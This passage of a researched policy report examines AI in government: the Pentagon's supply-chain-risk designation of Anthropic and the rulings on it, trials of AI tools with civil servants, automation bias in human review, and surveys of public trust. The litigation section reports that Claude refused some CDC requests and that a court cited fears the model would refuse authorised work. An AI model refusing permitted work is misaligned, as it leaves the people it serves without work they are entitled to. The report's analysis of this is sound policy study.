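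The label is one that the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

### Two courts, two answers

Because the department had used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The government had withdrawn its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, and conceded that the model was no riskier than other opaque AI. Its remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin noted that Hegseth had proposed to compel Anthropic's services days before calling it a threat, and that the department had continued to negotiate afterwards. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. She stressed that the department was free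 to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work the department considered authorised. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

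The difference between the statutes explains part of the disagreement, but the judges also read the same facts differently. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin considered this a minor fault because the agency had been using the commercial version and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit cited past refusals as support for the designation. The court also thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

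In this part of the ruling, the majority was concerned with restrictions inside the model, although Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. Law-following AI from any developer would need such restrictions, because someone has to train it to refuse unlawful requests. It should be compatible with "all lawful uses" in principle, but the department and the developer might disagree about what is lawful, and the department could then describe a refusal as a security risk.

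Both rulings were in force in November 2026. The department could exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

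### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The case for the government starts with elections. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that limit them. Anthropic is a private company that nobody elected, and its critics ask why it should be able to forbid lawful uses of AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, also raised a practical concern. He said on 20 November that a military supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so software that they may not use for weapons is a risk to it (Freedom Bunker, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

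The case for the supplier is that somebody outside the executive should be able to say no, especially once software replaces officials who could have refused. Johnnie Walters could keep the Nixon White House's list in his safe. If an AI system did his work, the company that built it might be one of the few parties still able to object. "Lawful" may also be a weak limit where the law is old. According to the Brennan Center, Anthropic was particularly concerned about software that would analyse location and financial records the military had bought commercially. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the D.C. Circuit that companies will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. Rozenshtein has taken Anthropic's side in this dispute, and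 the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from him supporting the company.

These positions are closer than the public argument suggests. Anthropic and Judge Lin both accepted that the department could take its business elsewhere, and Thayer accepts that a company can turn the department down. They disagree about whether the government may also punish the company for refusing by cutting it off from other customers. Ending a contract lets each side act on its own judgement, but if the government threatens the rest of a company's business, every other supplier also risks losing business by refusing.

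A supplier's refusal is a limited check. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI accepted a clause allowing "any lawful purposes", although the University of Oxford notes that it reportedly negotiated safeguards on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract is unpublished, and Congress did not oversee the negotiations. One company can delay a government and make it explain itself in public, but it cannot stop a determined government while rivals will do the work. The next company to refuse could also do so for reasons the public would not support, such as protecting its profits or a favoured politician. Limits set by Congress would answer the democratic objection and bind every supplier, but they would need a majority and probably a president willing to sign them.

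### What case reports can establish

Cases like these are useful for showing how a failure happened. They revealed that Australian officials left legal advice out of a Cabinet proposal and that a Dutch official received a risk score with no reasons attached, which percentages in an inventory could not have shown. Cases can also disprove general claims. Robodebt, for example, shows that career officials do not always resist unlawful policies.

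The four cases cannot show how often such failures happen, as Niu points out in *The Chancellor Trap*. The paper treats the inquiries and court records as illustrations of a mechanism, not as a representative sample, partly because failures leave a record that outsiders can trace when they become public controversies. Robodebt reached a royal commission after it had harmed hundreds of thousands of people, a court had exposed it and its opponents had won an election. A program that wrongly refused 50 people a year might never attract a journalist's attention. The four cases are consistent with a government in which nearly every automated system works well, and also with one in which most fail unnoticed.

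Inferring causes from failures alone is just as hard. In both the Australian and the Dutch case, a government lawyer warned in writing and superiors set the warning aside. These two cases do not establish that ignoring legal advice turns a bad system into a disaster. Lawyers may also warn about many projects that turn out well, and other projects may have stopped early because somebody listened, leaving no scandal to investigate. To find out which warnings matter, researchers would need the records of projects that did not fail, which no inquiry has had a reason to collect.

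## Trials and experiments with officials who use AI

Unlike case reports, trials can show whether AI usually makes officials better at their work, provided they compare staff who have the tool with similar staff who don't. The most reliable trials assign the tool at random, because otherwise the most enthusiastic staff tend to get it first. The largest government trial so far had no comparison group.

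### The British Copilot trials

In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 employees in 12 organisations a three-month licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day. This figure comes from a survey towards the end of the trial, in which 7,115 of the employees estimated how much time they saved daily by choosing from ranges that went from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the top one as 60 minutes.

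British civil servants typically work 7 hours and 24 minutes a day, so a saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of their time, or 13 days over 225 working days. The estimate depends heavily on who answered the survey. If the 64% of licence holders who did not reply had saved nothing, the average would have been 9 minutes, or 2% of the day. That assumption is extreme, since around 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month, but people who liked the tool may well have been more willing to answer the survey.

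Ministers presented the result with more confidence than the method supports. The press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, mentioned it alongside a goal of saving £45 billion, and a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), called the methodology "robust". The survey was better suited to finding out whether staff liked Copilot, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it.

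The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by comparing 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. After adjusting for job, background and enthusiasm for AI, the analysts estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, or about 4%. But licences had gone to staff who asked early or were nominated by colleagues, and the times were again self-reported, so some of the difference may still reflect enthusiasm. The trial also left out jobcentre staff, who deal with the public.

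The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looked more closely at individual tasks. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. It asked them all to keep a diary for a week, and 32% returned one. For each task, they estimated how long it took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without. They also recorded whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. Copilot seemed to save an hour and a half per generated image, but this became a loss of half an hour after the analysts allowed for discarded images and images that nobody would otherwise have made. The same adjustments reduced the saving from summarising research from 1.6 hours to 0.8.

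The analysts also watched six users and five non-users carry out set tasks, and scored the results for accuracy out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
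| Making PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Eleven people are too few to prove much, and the Copilot users may have been better at summarising and worse at Excel anyway. The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. But the analysts collected little data on productivity, so these findings do not rule out an effect.

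All three trials tested the Copilot of 2024 and early 2025. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable, so the size of the savings is out of date, but measuring them is still difficult.

### From minutes saved to better services

Saving time does not automatically improve a public service. Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers who each decide ten claims a day, and AI saves each of them 26 minutes a day. If they spend all of that time on claims, the office can decide 1,062 a day instead of 1,000. If they spend half of it on something else, the office can decide 1,031. Some users at the Department for Business and Trade spent the time they saved on training or a lunchtime walk, which may have benefited them but would not shorten a queue. And if every claim needs a medical assessor's report, and the assessors can write only 1,000 a day, the office will still decide 1,000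 claims a day.

The saved time may also be hard to use, because saving two or three minutes on each of ten emails does not give a caseworker an uninterrupted half-hour. Managers could instead cut the number of caseworkers by 6% and keep the service as it was, which would benefit taxpayers rather than claimants.

A trial would have to measure outcomes such as waiting times, wrong decisions and successful appeals to show whether a service had improved. None of the British evaluations did, and some newer trials don't either. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva et al., 2026) describes a planned trial of whether an AI tool helps Sri Lankan officials use research when they make policy. The trial will measure the officials' attitudes, their reported habits and how much they use the tool, but not whether their policies improve. It is due to end in January 2028.

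### Randomised trials

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Each person chose either a documents task or a data task and completed a test without AI. The researchers then gave about half of them, chosen at random, AI for the main task.

In the documents task, people answered questions about insurance companies' financial reports. Those with AI scored 17% higher and took 33 minutes instead of 50, by their own timing. In the data task, which used a large insurance dataset, people with AI scored 12% lower and were no faster. In the small British table, Copilot similarly helped with summaries and hurt data analysis.

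Averages also hid differences within the documents task. AI helped when the answer was in one section of a report, but people who used it did worse when they had to gather information from the whole document. People who had scored poorly in the first test gained the most. AI might therefore help an agency bring new staff up to standard but help little with its most complicated files.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Adjudicators have to establish why a person left their job. If the worker and the employer disagree, the adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both, and the exchange can take weeks. The researchers trained openly available language models on past claims to suggest topics and draft the questions. They ran a randomised trial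 on past cases, comparing adjudicators who had the tool, adjudicators who did not and the model working alone. The state's quality reviewers judged the results.

The tool brought no gain in quality or efficiency over adjudicators who worked unaided in the trial, although adjudicators rated it highly and the questions written with it were much better than those in the historical files. Many agencies would have adopted it on the ratings and the historical comparison alone. The unaided group therefore probably did better than the historical files too, perhaps because they had more time than usual or knew that somebody was assessing their work. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the software would have seemed responsible for an improvement that people could achieve without it. The tool may still have made adjudicators more consistent with one another, which would matter to claimants whose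 result depends on who gets their file.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from a trial in Los Angeles. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from charities that help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Those without help got 49% right, and those who saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question scored 21 percentage points higher on average.

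The researchers had written these suggestions in advance, and the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% depending on the caseworker. The results therefore do not depend on one model and should date more slowly than the Copilot figures. The gain was 8 points with the worst chatbots and 27 with the best. A real chatbot built for caseworkers in the city got 85% of the questions right. However, the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. Such a tool may help less in daily work, where people have to remember to open it, than it does in a test.

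In these trials, AI supplied a draft or an answer and a person decided what to do with it. None of them tested an AI agent that handles a case from start to finish.

### Whether people correct the machine

Many rules for government AI rely on human review, in which a person checks what the system proposes before it takes effect. The reviewer has to reject bad advice and accept good advice, and experiments suggest that people are unreliable at both. In the Los Angeles trial, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the easiest questions, which most caseworkers could answer correctly on their own. Caseworkers also ignored some good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% unaided, but they could have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion.

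*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports similarly mixed results among community health workers in India. On fairly clear-cut questions, they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers but also 58.7% of its incorrect ones, so they could only partly tell the two apart.

These rates imply that human review can make decisions worse when the system is already accurate. If the AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, reviewers who performed like the health workers would catch about 21 of its 50 errors but also reject about 145 correct answers. If every rejected correct answer led to a wrong decision, total errors would rise from 50 to about 175. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 27% of the time. Real reviewers might do better with training, more time or easy access to the rules, and some would look into a case further before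 overruling the system.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, identifies the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments in judges' real decisions. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the trial and found that the assessments did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that following the assessments alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

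Officials might also follow a machine mainly when it confirms what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), a study of three Dutch experiments with older predictive algorithms. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, and the pattern did not appear. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials may become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

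Unlike those algorithms, a language model can give reasons and cite sources. This could help a reviewer more than the unexplained risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits affair did. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found with doctors. When doctors had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the AI's citations did not support its advice. If at least one citation did, they kept it only 35% of the time. Among doctors who started with the wrong answer, supporting citations raised the share who switched to the right one from 34% to 77%.

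The effect of the citations may be smaller than these figures suggest. Participants judged whether a source supported the advice, and doctors who already found the advice plausible may have judged its sources more generously. Doctors also differ from benefits officials in training and in the evidence they use. But the result is a warning for any agency that plans to make AI safer by attaching references to each recommendation. Reviewers need time to read the references, and the conclusion can be wrong even when the reference is genuine.

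These experiments test whether people notice errors, which is only part of what a human official contributes. A reviewer who is poor at spotting a miscalculated benefit might still refuse an order to cut off the government's opponents, as Johnnie Walters refused to act on the Nixon White House's list. No participant was asked to approve anything plainly unlawful, so the experiments cannot show how well human review protects against deliberate abuse.

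### The danger of adopting AI too slowly

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI still want governments to adopt it faster. They expect companies and lobbyists to use AI to do more work more quickly, including efforts to influence the state. A regulator that does everything by hand could fall behind the firms it oversees. It might also depend on those firms to explain their own technology, because none of its staff have used AI seriously.

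Another argument for adopting AI steadily now is that it reduces the risk of reckless adoption in a crisis. During the pandemic, the share of American unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90% to 52%, according to Magesh and colleagues. A government that had already tested AI on ordinary claims might cope better with a similar surge, while one that had not might buy a system in a hurry and skip the tests. In Peterson's model, too, a government under pressure can automate faster than it builds safeguards.

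There is some evidence that government is adopting AI more slowly than the private sector. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of American private-sector job adverts but stayed at around 0.25% in the public sector. Adoption was also uneven within the government. Brookings found that the Defense Department accounted for 82% of the $675 million that federal agencies had committed to AI contracts by August 2023. If courts, legislatures and civilian regulators adopt AI last, power could shift towards the military and the rest of the executive without anybody intending it.

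These figures cover hiring and spending from several years ago and don't measure whether a regulator can do its job. The trials also give less reason to assume that adopting AI makes an agency more capable. Copilot licences may help a regulator summarise emails without making it any better at inspecting an AI company. Colorado's tool was carefully designed and popular with staff, but the trial found no measurable improvement in the quality or speed of their work. Hurried automation has also caused serious harm. Magesh and colleagues describe a system, introduced by Michigan in 2013, that falsely accused more than 20,000 unemployment claimants of fraud.

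The case for moving faster is therefore stronger for expertise and testing than for buying software in bulk. Colorado's labour department gave researchers secure access to its data and let adjudicators and quality reviewers spend time on the trial. As a result, it knows more about what such a tool can do than an agency that only counted satisfied users would.

### Lost skills and dependence on suppliers

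Faster adoption could also leave the state less capable if staff stop practising the work that AI does for them. *Evaluation findings*, the Australian government's evaluation of its own Copilot trial, quotes one participant who worried that Copilot could leave staff without "deep knowledge of topics". A user at the Department for Business and Trade had seen AI serve as "more of a crutch than a tool" in a previous job. A trial lasting a few months could not confirm these fears.

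Better evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI at the same clinics, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, and reading a benefits file is very different from watching a video image. But it measured how well people work when the tool is switched off, which the trials with officials did not test after a long period of use. An agency could test this cheaply by having staff decide a few cases a month without AI and comparing the results over time.

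Losing skills would also weaken human review. The Los Angeles caseworkers did badly when given wrong suggestions, even on questions that people like them could usually answer without help. A reviewer who had never learned the rules would have even less reason to doubt the AI.

Dependence on a supplier can develop quickly. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade, especially those with disabilities, found it hard to readjust when their Copilot licences ended after three months. A participant in the Australian evaluation feared "vendor lock-in", where switching suppliers becomes too costly or disruptive. A supplier can then raise its prices or change its product with little risk of losing the customer. The relationship can also end abruptly, as it did between Anthropic and the US Defense Department.

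Colorado avoided some of this by running open models on a system the state controlled, which it did mainly to protect claimants' data. No company could withdraw or change those models without the state's agreement. However, the state had to give up the strongest commercial models, and an agency that runs its own system also needs people who can maintain and test it.

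## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Trials with officials leave out the people who receive their decisions. Most of those people cannot switch to another tax office or benefits agency, so it matters whether they trust the one they have. The evidence on this often seems contradictory because "trust" can mean four different things:

- trust in AI itself, such as believing a chatbot's answer
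- trust in the government that uses AI
- acceptance of a particular decision, such as a refused visa
- confidence that the government will regulate AI well

One person can have different levels of trust in AI, the government, the government's use of AI and its regulation of AI. For example, a man might use a chatbot every day, dislike the current government, accept software that renews his parking permit and expect the legislature to regulate AI companies badly.

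The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Yet Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 66% used it with some regularity, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 53% of employees trusted it for work. Many people evidently use a tool that they don't fully trust, perhaps because they can check its answer or ignore it, but they can't ignore a government decision such as a tax demand.

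Answers to general questions about AI may also be a poor guide to what people think of the systems that could take over officials' work. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 Americans what type of AI first came to mind. The most common answer was chatbots (29%), and fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents.

### How wording changes the answer

Most of the large surveys on AI and government are about regulation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew surveys in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Pew asked 28,333 adults outside the United States and 3,605 Americans how much they trusted their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% had a lot of trust or some, and a median of 32% had little or none. The share with trust ranged from 89% in India to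 22% in Greece. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not.

In February 2026 Pew asked Americans how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. 25% had at least some, and 67% had little or none. When Pew asked the same question in August 2024, 29% had at least some confidence. Between those two surveys, 11 months before the second, a differently worded question about trust had produced a figure of 44%. The difference in wording probably explains most of the apparent 15-point rise and 19-point fall, though some of the movement may be real, because a new president took office in January 2025.

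Pew's 2025 question asked Americans about their trust in "the United States", in a list that included China and the European Union, while the 2026 question asked about their confidence in the government. "Some trust" was the second-highest of four answers in 2025, but "some" confidence was the third of five in 2026. In 2026, 5% of Americans chose the top two levels, so an article could accurately report the result as either 5% or 25%, depending on whether it counted "some". To find out which difference between the questions mattered most, Pew would have to assign the two versions at random within one survey.

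Other pollsters got different results again. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, a period that overlapped with Pew's American fieldwork. According to Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans in that survey trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, against a 30-country average of 54%. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in a January 2026 Fox News poll, 36% had confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023.

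| Survey of Americans | Date | Question | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Pew Research Center) | August 2024 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 29% |
| Pew (Poushter and colleagues) | March 2025 | Trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively | 44% |
| Ipsos (Stanford HAI) | March–April 2025 | Trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly | 31% |
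| Fox News (RealClearPolling) | January 2026 | Confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly | 36% |
| Pew (Pew Research Center) | February 2026 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 25% |

Even the ranking of countries depends on the survey. The United States came last in the Ipsos survey but ranked above Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan in Pew's, although Ipsos covered those four countries too. A trend is therefore worth reporting only if the same pollster asked the same question each time.

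### Answers that follow opinions of the government

People's answers to these questions also depend partly on who is in power. In August 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The national total rose by only five points because the fall among Republicans partly offset the rise among Democrats.

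Results from other countries also suggest that trust in a government to handle AI often reflects general attitudes towards that government. In India, 35% of adults told Pew they had heard nothing about AI and another 19% gave no answer, yet 89% trusted their country to regulate it. Many of those who trusted India on AI must have been expressing general trust in the country. Nigerians were much more likely to trust the United States or China to regulate AI (79% each) than to trust Nigeria (46%). Poushter and colleagues found that people who like a foreign power are generally more willing to trust it on AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes, cites a Thai study in which trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government overall.

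This limits how well public distrust can restrain a leader. If a president uses AI to apply the administration's preferences across every agency, as Rozenshtein fears, the president's supporters may be the least worried, and their distrust might return only when the other party takes over the system.

### The same decision by a person, by AI or by both

Researchers can use experiments to separate opinions of AI from opinions of the government, by describing the same decision to everyone and changing only who makes it. In a 2020 German experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions in the European Union made by politicians, by AI or by both together. Participants tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the joint arrangement as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but lower on how much say it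 gave citizens. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarises the finding as a preference for AI that supports people over AI that replaces them. The experiment was about political decisions, but people may feel differently about an official who handles their own case.

For *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Laszlo Horvath and colleagues described AI systems for processing visas and parking permits to people in the UK, and varied several features of each system at random. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable. So did greater accuracy, a right of appeal, more transparency and having no private company involved. But for parking permits, people preferred a limited human role to one with a lot of discretion. This may be because parking permits need little judgement, so giving an official wide discretion mainly adds a risk of delay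 or favouritism. Human involvement did little to make up for a system's faults, such as inaccuracy.

Perceived fairness also depends heavily on the outcome. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked online workers about an algorithm that decided who received a qualification on the website where they worked. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of being told the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. The study was not set in government, but it suggests that a benefits agency could raise its fairness ratings simply by approving more claims.

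These studies used different decisions and scales, so nobody can rank the influences on acceptance precisely. The outcome of the decision is probably the strongest influence on the person concerned. Among the things an agency can change without changing its decisions, the evidence is strongest for a human role and a right of appeal. People seem to object most when AI decides alone and they have no one to appeal to. The evidence on stakes is weaker, because high-stakes and low-stakes decisions, such as those on visas and parking permits, also differ in other ways.

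The preference for a human role creates a problem for people who design safeguards, because in the experiments with caseworkers and health workers, those who checked AI advice missed many of its errors. An agency could therefore make a system more acceptable by adding a human reviewer, even if that reviewer corrects very few errors.

Acceptance can also change over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys of about 1,500 Swiss residents each, one before ChatGPT's launch and one after. The surveys covered seven kinds of decision, including loans, medical diagnoses and the release of prisoners. Respondents rated a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" in 30% of answers, up from 23%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. Events other than ChatGPT's launch may explain the change, but it still counts against the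 idea that people will accept automated decisions once they get used to AI.

### Whether transparency raises trust

Survey respondents often say that transparency would make them trust government AI. In a 2024 Portuguese survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, transparency and strong regulation were the two most important factors. In experimental research in Belgium, however, Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues (2023) told people about the safeguards on government AI projects, such as human oversight and protection against discrimination. This had little or no effect on their trust or their support for the projects. Their existing trust in government, trust in AI and privacy concerns were much better predictors.

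Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested two kinds of transparency with stories about a refused visa and a suspected case of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the results were not consistent across the two stories. This is plausible, since few visa applicants could learn anything from the code but most could understand that a bank statement was missing.

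Transparency can also lower trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats citizens as principals who delegate work to AI, and describes an experiment on the use of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Some participants read only about the benefits of AI. Others also read about one of three risks: that the state might come to depend on the system, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could properly assess them. Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. Reading about a risk as well sharply reduced both.

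A government that wants to be trusted therefore has a motive to advertise the benefits of its AI and keep quiet about the risks. If the risks are real, the participants who lost trust had the better-informed opinion. Transparency may be more useful to auditors, journalists and courts than to the average citizen. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5% of the AI systems it identified were in the public register. This finding probably did not increase trust, but parliament learned from it what to fix.

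### What people do

Distrust seems to affect whether people use chatbots. About half of American adults didn't use one in February 2026. Of those non-users, 54% told the Pew Research Center that concern about personal information was a major reason, and 45% said the same of doubts about accuracy.

The equivalent for a public service would be someone who does not claim a benefit because AI will handle the application. This is plausible, since 71% of Americans in the same survey expected AI to make their personal information less secure. If an agency introduced AI in some offices before others, researchers could test whether this happens by comparing how many eligible people applied at offices with and without it. Complaints are harder to interpret, because a fall might mean that people are satisfied, do not know software was involved, or have given up.

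Despite the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands and Robodebt in Australia, 68% of Dutch adults and 65% of Australians told Pew in early 2025 that they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The median across the countries surveyed was 55%. Trust might still have been higher without the scandals, and Pew asked about regulation, not about the agencies responsible for them. A proper test would interview the same people before and after a scandal and ask specifically about the tax or benefits office. Because researchers can't predict scandals, they would need a survey that was already running for another purpose.

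### The 2026 exit poll

AI was an issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, which gave the Democrats control of Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the combined 56% as voters influenced by "AI and data centers". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, conclude that voters seem to have given legislators a mandate to act on AI policy.

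The figure measures salience, or how much an issue matters to people, but not which side they are on. A voter who feared rising electricity bills and a voter who wanted construction jobs could both have called data centres a major factor. The separate finding that 76% opposed a new data centre in their community does show which side people are on, but only on whether to put the building there.

People opposed data centres mostly for local reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026, in which 65% opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Someone could oppose a data centre because of its water use and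 still be happy for Veterans Affairs to answer calls with AI.

Voters could also call more than one issue major, and in the national results that CBS News (2026) published, roughly nine in ten said this about corruption and about as many about the cost of living. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes, or people who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's position.

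The poll shows that politicians now have an electoral reason to pay attention to AI, but not whether voters want stricter limits on AI in government. Voters who want such limits might still doubt that Congress will impose them.

### Trust and legitimacy

People can trust a bad system, so more trust is not always better. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. It sends curt letters, and 30% of those claimants appeal. If the wrongly refused are as likely to appeal as the rest, and all of them who appeal win, the office corrects 30 of its 100 errors. It then uses a language model to write warm, detailed letters, and the appeal rate falls to 10%. A survey would probably show that trust had improved, but the office would now correct only 10 errors and leave 90 people without money they were owed.

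Legitimacy differs from trust. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines it as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. Better performance could increase trust without settling who should decide. For example, a taxpayer may accept the tax office's right to collect taxes while expecting it to make mistakes, and may deny that a private company has any right to set the bill even if they trust its software to be more accurate.

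Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms let far more people publish, but many users still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, which hears appeals and publishes its reasoning. Abiri thinks such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot explain why the company should hold that power. The same question arises when a government relies on a commercial model whose training influences how applicants are treated.

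He proposes three principles for making AI more legitimate: institutions that the public already recognises should set the important rules, people should get reasons they can understand, and anyone affected should be able to get an impartial review that can correct both the decision and the rule behind it. The experiments on appeals and explanations fit these principles fairly well, although they measured acceptance of hypothetical systems rather than of real authority.

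This definition is weak because it also depends on what people believe. The public can believe that a government is acting rightfully when it is breaking the law, as many Australians may have done in Robodebt's early years. Language models make this worse because they can produce a clear and familiar explanation for any decision, including one made for another reason. Peterson's abusive executive could easily send every victim such an explanation in a polite letter. Of Abiri's three principles, the second look is the hardest to fake, provided the reviewer can see the real grounds for a decision and has the power to reverse it.

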